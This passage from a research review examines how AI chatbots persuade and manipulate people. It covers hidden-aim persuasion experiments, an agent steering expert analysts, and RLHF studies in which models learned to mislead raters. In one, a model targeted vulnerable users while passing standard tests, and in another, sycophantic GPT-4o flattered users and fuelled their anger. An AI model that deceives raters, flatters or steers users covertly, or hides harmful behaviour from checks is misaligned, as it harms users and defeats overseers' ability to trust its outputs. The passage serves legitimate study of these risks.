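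Some cues may backfire. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those that vilified an out-group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to fear or guilt mainly when a person is already resisting, which would make the appeals look ineffective even if they helped a little. Assigning cues to conversations at random would show whether the cues themselves cause these differences.

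Akbulut and colleagues say that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions change). The policy results fit this reasonably well, as does Sabour and colleagues' finding that adding a list of tactics to a hidden aim made little difference. The finance and health results are less clear. In finance, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of strengthened beliefs from 42% to 49%, and in health it significantly raised both measures of belief. The team did not count cues in either experiment, so we don't know whether more cues caused these gains. The hidden-aim prompt also forbade invention and deception, and that restriction may have mattered more than the cues.

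### What this means for tests that read only the model's output

Many safety tests examine what a model writes without measuring how people react to it. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions and recorded whether they tried. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Such tests are useful because a model can't persuade anyone if it refuses to argue, and they are inexpensive to run and expose nobody to the arguments.

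Its results are much less informative about the models that comply. One policy chatbot used more than three times as many cues as the other, but their effects on people were nearly equal. A model that presents only the facts on one side could pass a cue test perfectly and still change as many minds as one that frightens people.

Simulated users introduce a further error. When the DeepMind team replaced the participants with a language model playing the user, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 22.3% from the one given only a hidden aim. Both figures are more than double those from real conversations. The team thinks this is probably because simulated people converse differently. The team could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would see the replies, so the figures may not be strictly comparable.

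Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar mismatch between two generations of its models. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an experiment with 610 people in the UK found no significant difference in how much the models influenced participants. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. Google relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model has reached its danger threshold for manipulation, which requires substantial changes in belief and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It judged Gemini 3 Pro to be well short of this threshold. Google's report on its newer model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), lists cyberattacks, biological weapons information and evading oversight as areas where the model may be nearing a threshold, but not manipulation.

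Counting cues is still useful because Akbulut and colleagues regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful even if it fails. But measuring how much influence a model has requires an experiment on people.

### Was it manipulation at all?

The comparison with cards has an obvious weakness. People in the chatbot groups could raise doubts, ask for explanations and get replies that addressed what they had said, while people given cards could not. The chatbot groups probably also received more information. The team suggests that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. Some of the 30-point gap in finance could therefore come from the chatbot helping people understand the funds.

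Comparing the two chatbots isolates manipulation better, since both held conversations and both had hidden aims. In that comparison, telling the model to manipulate added about 3 points to switching in policy, 3 in finance and 14 in health, and only the health figure is statistically significant. The study has no chatbot without an aim, such as Sabour's neutral adviser. A single experiment with a neutral chatbot, a one-sided chatbot, cards and a group that received nothing could separate the effect of talking from the effect of steering.

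Participants may also have been persuaded by good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they call their measure persuasive efficacy. The tasks also had no set right answers. A risky fund can be the right choice over five years, and the supplements were a deliberate trade-off between strength and safety. Staking the extra dollar was sensible on the terms participants saw. A rise would gain them a dollar and a fall would cost them 50 cents, so they would lose money on average only if a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise. Asking to see a professional adviser would usually count as prudent.

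The design partly answers this objection. The chatbot argued for the risky fund with some people and for the stable fund with others, and likewise for and against each policy. If it was effective in both directions, its success didn't depend on which side had the better case. But someone who hears only one side and doesn't know that an opponent selected the evidence can reason well and still be misled. The problem is then missing information, as it partly was in the two-button task. To identify an error of reasoning, researchers would have to tell some participants that the chatbot was presenting one side and check whether they discounted its arguments enough.

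### Information or bias?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation made chatbots more persuasive, but the effect was small compared with the gains from larger models and from training for persuasiveness. They tested three ways of personalising. They put the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it into the model's prompt. They trained models on conversations together with such opinions and nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a separate program to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. If hidden weaknesses in people's psychology were the main route of influence, a chatbot that knew more about its user should persuade much better.

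The amount of information mattered more. The team used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them use more of these claims. This is a correlation across methods, so something else about the more persuasive models could explain the difference. Removing the information is a more direct test, and chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a news report on this research and a related study. The most common tactic was to be polite and give evidence.

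Akbulut and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. They suggest researchers may mean different things by "personalisation". Knowing someone's party and opinions is different from knowing what makes them anxious, so the small effect in politics does not rule out a larger effect when a scammer has read a victim's messages for a week.

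Influence through information can still mislead. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the models promoting the theory as more informative. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced the effect of the misleading conversations. This suggests that much of the models' power to mislead came from falsehoods, which can work without exploiting a cognitive bias.

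Biases probably account for a minor part of AI influence in single political conversations, at least if bias means a leaning that a program must predict and then exploit. The DeepMind policy results fit this, since a chatbot whose replies mostly contained no manipulative cue did nearly as well as one that used such cues often. The evidence comes mostly from political opinions, where facts are plentiful and few people know many of them. We can infer less from it about purchases or relationships.

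Time and attention are cognitive limits too, and a large volume of claims may exploit them. Nobody can check dozens of claims in a short conversation, and a listener may take their number as a sign that the case is strong. In the DeepMind policy experiments, participants could not have checked the claims anyway, because the rules forbade them to leave the browser window. To test whether this matters, researchers could have a chatbot make the same mixture of true and false claims to two groups and give only one group time and a search engine. If checking removed most of the effect of the false claims, the chatbot would have been exploiting people's inability to check, even though it never used an emotional tactic or predicted a bias.

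### From an assigned conversation to ordinary use

King cautions that behaviour in these laboratory studies may not predict real-world behaviour, partly because participants had to discuss the assigned topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a less artificial setting with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and part of that group then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

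The same kind of technology therefore had a large effect when people sat through an argument and almost none when the chatbot had to wait for a relevant point in the conversation. The effect carried over less well between these two settings than between any of the DeepMind domains. But this may be specific to subjects that people seldom raise with a chatbot. Someone choosing a fund or a supplement asks for advice on exactly what a seller wants to influence, so a chatbot with a hidden commercial aim would have a chance to persuade them immediately. An eight-week experiment on shopping advice would be a better guide to that risk than either study.

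### What EU law counts as harm

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, sets a narrower test than a change of belief. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

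The DeepMind evaluation measured some of these elements. It counted manipulative techniques in one domain, and the comparison with cards is evidence that some people made choices they would not otherwise have made. It did not measure whether the chatbot had impaired anyone's ability to decide, and participants could lose at most a few dollars. A company could therefore comply with Article 5 even if its model had high odds ratios on this test. It could also break Article 5 with a model whose odds ratios were modest, if the model used deception to push even a small share of users into ruinous investments.

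## Expert analysts and questions with more than one good answer

Two competent experts can often answer the same question differently without either being wrong. An AI adviser may still influence which answer they give, but researchers can't measure that influence by counting errors, as they can in chess or when a chatbot pushes options that are worse for the user. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) presents an experiment by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin that used coin flips to measure this influence.

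### The farm programme

Fifty professional analysts took part, all of whom knew causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates how much one thing changes another. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience. They spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll it out to all farms or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%, but the board had not said how to measure productivity.

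Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options for the four choices each analyst had to make along the way:

- what to measure: crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- how to compare farms: by difference-in-differences, which compares how much enrolled and other farms changed over the same period, or by levels adjustment, which compares their productivity directly and corrects for other differences between them
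- which farms to cover: those enrolled, or the whole membership
- how to weight the farms: equally, or by how much they produce

Both options were defensible each time, but they could lead to different conclusions. For example, a cooperative might have two farms, one that grows 900 tonnes and gains 1% from the advice and another that grows 100 tonnes and gains 9%. The average gain is 5% if the farms count equally and 1.8% if they are weighted by production, and only the 5% passes the board's threshold. An analyst could reasonably report either figure, because the 5% describes the average farm and the 1.8% describes the total harvest.

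For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. A prompt hidden from the analysts told the agent to argue honestly for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Another coin flip decided whether the agent would favour rolling out the service or discontinuing it.

### Why a coin flip can replace an answer key

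Suppose that, without advice, 80 out of 100 analysts would choose yield per hectare and the other 20 would choose yield relative to costs. If the agent recommended yield per hectare to all of them, 80% would agree with it even if it had influenced nobody. Now suppose that a coin flip decides each recommendation, so that the agent recommends yield per hectare to 50 analysts and yield relative to costs to the other 50. Without any influence, 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the second 50 would agree with the agent, or 50% overall.

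If a share s of analysts prefers one option, expected agreement without influence is ½ × s + ½ × (1 − s), which equals ½ for any s. Agreement above 50% therefore measures influence, and nobody has to decide which option is better.

The coin flips were necessary because the agent favors certain options even when it has no assigned side. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, notes that such an agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts using an ordinary agent had mostly chosen those options too, the agent might have influenced them, or they might already have preferred them.

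The analysts followed the agent in 86% of the four methodological choices. To see how much influence this implies, let p be the share who choose an option when the agent favours it and q the share who choose it when the agent favours the alternative. Then:

agreement = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − q), so p − q = 2 × agreement − 1

With 86% agreement, the difference is 72 percentage points, which matches Herdagdelen and colleagues' estimate. If no analyst deliberately did the opposite of the agent's advice, the coin determined about 72 of every 100 choices. The analysts would have made the other 28 the same way whatever the agent advised, and about half of those happened to match its advice.

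Fifty analysts made 200 choices. If the agent had no influence, agreement would usually fall between 43 and 57%, or between 36 and 64% if each analyst agreed with the agent either every time or never. Chance therefore doesn't plausibly explain the 86% agreement. But the method can't show which individual choices the agent changed or whether any of them were worse.

### How often analysts followed the agent

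Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the rate for each choice. The last column applies the formula above.

| Choice | Agreed with the agent | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight farms | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | 81% | 62 points |

Each rate comes from only 50 decisions, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

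When analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own, they reversed it in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed, but in only 6% if it agreed. The 6% serves as a baseline, since people sometimes change their minds without pressure. The agent spoke first in 77% of decisions, so the analyst could have spoken first in at most 46. The 60% is therefore probably based on about two dozen decisions and has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The gap between 60% and 6% is still far too wide to be chance.

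Stating a preference first also seems to give analysts some protection from the agent's influence. When they did so, they ended up on the agent's side about 77% of the time (the average of 60% and 94%), compared with a little under 90% otherwise. But analysts chose when to speak first, and may have done so when they already felt sure.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to the agent's influence. With only 50 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The analysts were also new to farming. People who knew the industry might have had firmer views on how to measure its productivity.

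### From four choices to a recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured a roll-out, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. Analysts could also recommend a one-year trial. With about 25 analysts in each group, the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points.

The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid gives two p-values for the effect on the recommendation, counting the trial as a possible answer: 0.037 in a simple comparison and 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for some of the analysts' characteristics. Both come from one-tailed tests, which count only chance results in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double them, to 0.07 and 0.14, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team registered its analysis plan only after 17 participants had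 started, which hardly matters for an effect of 72 points but is a reason for more caution about a borderline result.

When analysts made a recommendation, they had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for opinion. But the agent had already influenced that estimate. Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue using only the sides the agent was assigned on the four earlier choices, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation in a new sample, but the mechanism is plausible. An agent could change the recommendation without mentioning it, by favouring methods that raise or lower the estimate.

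The recommendation also comes closest to having a right answer. An analyst who estimates a 1% gain and still recommends a roll-out breaks the board's rule by their own figures. The side the agent took on the recommendation raised the rate of such mismatches by 23 percentage points, but this could be chance (p = 0.11).

### Persuaded, saving effort or unaware

The high rate of agreement doesn't explain why analysts followed the agent. It may have persuaded them. TecnoAndroid argues that accepting a convincing, methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's independence. The agent was supposed to argue honestly, and there was a real case for every option.

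But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Unlike the people choosing between Google DeepMind's invented supplements, these analysts were trained in the methods and could have supplied many of the missing arguments themselves. If they had fully weighed both sides, a coin flip should have made much less difference.

Saving effort explains more of the pattern. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which resembles Simon's satisficing. When both options are acceptable, analysts who satisfice will usually stop at whichever one the agent mentions first. That sensibly saves time when the choice matters little, but here the choice of method could determine the recommendation. Satisficing explains the reversals less well, because those analysts already had an acceptable option. They may have found it easier to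 agree than to argue, or the agent may have given them a reason they hadn't considered.

Analysts may also not have noticed the influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind as calling this classic subconscious manipulation.

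The evidence for that is weak. When asked why they chose a method, people usually give a reason without saying where they first heard it. Some of the agent's arguments were probably standard ones that an analyst working alone would also have given. Researchers could check this by counting how often the same arguments appear in answers from analysts who had no agent. Near-verbatim repetition is harder to explain as coincidence, but it shows only where the wording came from, and people can knowingly adopt someone else's wording.

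Analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately but seem to have been less aware of how much the agent had influenced those decisions. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced people who considered the recommendation their own about as much as those who credited the agent with the larger role. KIberblick reports that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else, and that none of them guessed that someone had assigned its positions.

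Experts can miss such influences even when no AI is involved. In an example cited by an essay in The Transmitter, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and their sentences moved towards the number they rolled. Psychologists call this anchoring, and KIberblick suggests that the agent set an anchor by speaking first. But unlike a dice roll, the agent's position came with reasons. Giving some analysts only the recommendation and others the arguments as well would show how much the arguments add.

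All three explanations could be partly right, but none of them makes this a case of exploitation, because the agent was not acting on a prediction of how analysts would err, and nobody established that they had erred. Someone else could still use the result to exploit analysts. For example, a consultant who wanted the board to roll out the service could set the agent to favour the methods that gave the highest estimate, expecting most analysts not to examine the alternatives.

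### Faster work and fewer serious errors

The researchers had recruited 61 analysts, but 11 chose to work without an agent. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, compares the two groups. Analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, and those without one took 90. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious errors, compared with six of the 11 without one. A reviewer can identify a serious flaw in the method or code as a mistake, which isn't true of the four choices between defensible methods.

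Chance would produce such a large gap in errors less than once in a thousand times. But the analysts without an agent had chosen to work that way and were less experienced on average, so they might have been slower and made more mistakes anyway.

Inexperience may not account for the whole gap. About 16 of the analysts with an agent, nearly a third, had at most two years of experience. Even if those 16 had made all three of the serious errors found among analysts with an agent, their serious error rate would have been about 19%, compared with 55% in the group without an agent. This suggests that the agent helped, but the numbers are small and the groups may also have differed in skill or motivation. Assigning agents at random would have settled the question and shown which methods analysts prefer when they work alone.

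### Many teams with the same agent

An organisation might accept this influence in exchange for faster work with fewer mistakes, especially if either method is acceptable. The problem grows when many teams use the same model. Suppose ten teams study the same question with agents that all favour one method, and each team follows its agent 86% of the time. On average, 8.6 of the ten teams would choose that method, and all ten would choose it 22% of the time. If the teams chose independently and had no overall preference, all ten would pick the same method only 0.2% of the time. A reader might take the agreement as strong evidence for the result, although much of it came from the shared model.

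These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. The experiment also covered only one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Still, the agent was consistent when it had no assigned side, so different teams could often receive the same advice.

KIberblick points out that a review looking only for errors won't find this kind of influence, since nothing about the chosen method is wrong. The study suggests that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the analyst's view first. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

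An analyst could also run all 16 combinations of the four choices and report how many pass the threshold. This takes little extra work when an agent writes the code. The board would then see whether the conclusion depended on the method, even if the analyst had not noticed the agent's influence.

### When the AI's hints are wrong

Researchers can count errors by choosing questions with known answers and having the AI suggest wrong answers. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro did this in five experiments with 3,132 people and released the results in July 2026. According to TecnoAndroid, participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw a deliberately wrong AI hint, they were far less likely to do so. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and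 penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

This is evidence of harm that the analyst experiment could not provide. But accuracy can fall either because people give up correct answers or because undecided people accept wrong ones. Suppose that, without a hint, 50 people out of 100 say they don't know, 30 answer correctly and 20 answer wrongly. Accuracy among those who answer is 60%. If the 50 undecided people then accept a wrong hint and everyone else keeps their answer, accuracy falls to 30%. The 50 have still made a mistake, because they could have said that they didn't know, but misleading them is easier than changing the mind of someone who knows the answer.

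*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment on the harder case, in which people start out confident and correct. The final question for each of 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for a wrong answer, so any move towards its position was a move away from the correct one. Some students received only a written hint, without a conversation, so the effect of talking to the assistant can be separated from the effect of seeing its answer.

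However, following a wrong hint can be reasonable. If an assistant is right 90% of the time on questions that a person answers correctly 30% of the time, always following it triples the person's score, even though it guarantees an error whenever the assistant is wrong. Experiments in which every hint is wrong therefore show how much damage bad advice can do, but not whether people rely on AI too much in ordinary use. To measure that, researchers would have to mix right and wrong hints in realistic proportions and check whether people can tell them apart.

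The analyst experiment doesn't show how many analysts would have accepted a bad method, because the agent offered only defensible ones. Researchers could repeat it with a fifth choice in which one method is clearly wrong, and have the agent recommend that method to half the analysts. Comparing the two halves would show how often the agent's recommendation led analysts into error. The other four choices would still measure the agent's influence when neither method is wrong.

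## When training rewards what human raters approve

Sabour's advisers had a hidden aim because researchers wrote one into the prompt, and Dezfouli's adversary learned to steer people because its scoring rule rewarded that. A language model can learn to exploit human error even when its developers want only correct and helpful answers. This can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. People judge a sample of the model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model. The reward model is a human model because it predicts which answers a person will approve. If people tend to miss certain errors, it will predict approval for answers that contain them.

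### Two ways to raise approval

Suppose that a rater approves every correct answer and catches 70% of the wrong ones. Let a be the share of answers that are correct and c the share of wrong answers that the rater catches. An answer loses approval only if it is wrong and the rater notices, so:

approval = 1 − (1 − a) × c

A model that is right 60% of the time starts with an approval rate of 72%. Training could raise this to 79% in two ways:

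| | Answers correct | Wrong answers caught | Approval | Answers both wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 70% | 72% | 12% |
| More answers correct | 70% | 70% | 79% | 9% |
| Errors harder to notice | 60% | 52.5% | 79% | 19% |

Training rewards a model equally for giving more accurate answers and for giving answers that are harder to check, so the approval signal doesn't favor accuracy. A model can learn to give answers that are hard to check without anyone intending it, because its answers vary and training reinforces whatever the approved ones have in common.

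The formula also shows when lowering the catch rate raises approval more than improving accuracy does. An extra percentage point of accuracy adds c points of approval, or 0.7 here, while a one-point fall in the catch rate adds 1 − a, or 0.4. At this catch rate, the fall adds more on tasks where the model is right less than 30% of the time. A lower catch rate also weakens the incentive to be accurate, because each extra point of accuracy adds only 0.525 points of approval once raters catch 52.5% of errors.

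### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first controlled test of this with real raters. They used two tasks where answers could be checked for correctness. In one, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

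For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on tests of their own. They judged answers from before and after training, to 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which, and earned more when they were right. They could not see the answer key. It came from three to five people working without a time limit for the passages, and was a set of 34 tests on average for the programs.

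The team trained the passage model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two models. The team rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests. This rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

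| Training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points under the general reward. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

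The programming raters caught about 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards, almost the same drop as in the worked example. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's critique of the experiment, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, puts the starting model's accuracy at about 35%. With 65% of programs wrong, an 18-point fall in the catch rate should raise approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by 14.3 points, so errors that were harder to notice could account for most of the rise.

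Raters used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. Depending on how the model was trained, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the training. When Wen and colleagues trained other models on the answer key, those models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the approval signal caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

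The experiment had no group of raters with unlimited time, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were caused by the time limit. The passage task was also very hard to judge in three minutes. Even before training, raters were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Wen and colleagues then tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. A detector that finds deliberately planted faults may therefore miss ones that arise by accident.

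### A training setup with little chance to be right

Chandna and colleagues found serious flaws in the passage experiment. The training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. In roughly 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

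The model could gain almost no reward through the formula's first route, higher accuracy, because it usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one. The main way left to gain reward was to argue more convincingly.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward training with full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or correct the other two training setups. The programming setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, though they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

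*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who lack time to check a long document. The second argument is partly convincing, because people often judge answers without reading the source. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the source from the model too.

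The human results still show that people approve more wrong answers from a model trained this way. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model when correct answers are attainable. The programming result is the strongest of the three, although it comes from ten raters and only just passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.049).

### Simulated users who reward harm

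Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This allows more targeted exploitation, because a user's messages contain information about the person who will rate the reply. With paid raters, the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with language models playing the users. The simulated users discussed personal problems, booked travel, asked for advice about risky choices or raised political questions. Some gave higher ratings to replies that would harm a real person, for example by encouraging drug use. The chatbot had ordinary safety training and mostly behaved well at first. After a few rounds of training on these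 ratings, it gave harmful replies in all four settings.

In the conversations about personal problems, the team then reduced the share of users who rewarded harm to 2%. The trained chatbot behaved harmfully with those users and appropriately with the other 98%. Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval, because encouraging everyone's harmful plans would lose approval from 98% of users and encouraging nobody's would lose it from 2%. The chatbot distinguished the groups using descriptions of the users' characters, which did not have to state that a user was gullible.

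This behaviour is hard to find by sampling. Even if the chatbot misbehaved in every conversation with the 2%, a random check of 100 conversations would miss all of them about 13% of the time. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

Two attempted fixes had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up three-quarters of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

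Experiments with simulated users can show that a model will learn during training to identify vulnerable users if they exist and are recognisable from what they write. The experiments can't measure how common such users are, because the researchers decided which users would reward harm and instructed them to do so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic, since users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience. Real users might also be less consistent, approving of bad advice today and complaining next week when its effects appear.

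The team did not test real users because doing so would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Their results are therefore evidence about the training method but provide little evidence of how often people would be harmed.

### What happened with real users

Two companies have since described training on feedback from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, the heart that a user can attach to a message. They compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts from users:

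| Weight on hearts in training | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so the 28% increase raised them from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 messages. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, including to users who had typed gibberish.

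This confirms with real people that training on approval can raise approval while making a chatbot less helpful, at least as judged by a reward model trained on experts' preferences. It isn't clear evidence that the chatbot exploited a cognitive limit, because giving a heart to a friendly goodbye is a habit but hardly an error. The program that predicted hearts was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, which is more worrying when such a program is the main reward.

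OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 was a more serious failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the feedback data.

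A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried it liked it. It began to withdraw the update three days later and said it would start testing for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, before each release. Using approval both to train the model and to test it made the sycophancy harder to see, because the users in the test liked the same replies that the training had rewarded.

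Approval training may also make it harder to check a model's answers by questioning them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model asked to reconsider tends to treat the question as evidence that it was wrong. A rater who sees the model change its answer can't tell whether it corrected an error or just gave in. The researchers think RLHF explains this tendency, but they couldn't examine the models' internals to confirm it.

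### Asking for the rating later

One proposed fix is to ask for a rating only after the rater has seen the result of the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advised simulated customers. A customer who bought a product that did not meet a stated need scored −1, one who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price.

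When customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction but lowered their average score below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. When they saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, both satisfaction and the average score rose. The delay raises c in the formula because a false claim about a product becomes obvious once the customer has it.

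The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. The chatbot can't influence them by what it tells the customer, so it gains nothing by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues also tested the method in a study with real people, and it improved both outcomes and satisfaction. The method should work best where outcomes are quick and easy to predict, as with a television that lacks the promised resolution. A simulation of how a pension choice will turn out is far more likely to miss the relevant harm.

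Most of these experiments used small models that developers have long since replaced. Wen's team trained Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder models with 7 billion parameters, Williams's team mainly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Liang's team trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of similar size. The incentive in the formula applies to any model, but its strength varies. A better model makes fewer errors on the same task, so it gains less from hiding them. But people also give better models harder tasks, where errors are more difficult to catch, so the two effects could offset each other.

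### What 1.5 million conversations show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm to users' judgement in everyday chatbot use. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Another Claude model rated the conversations to protect users' privacy.

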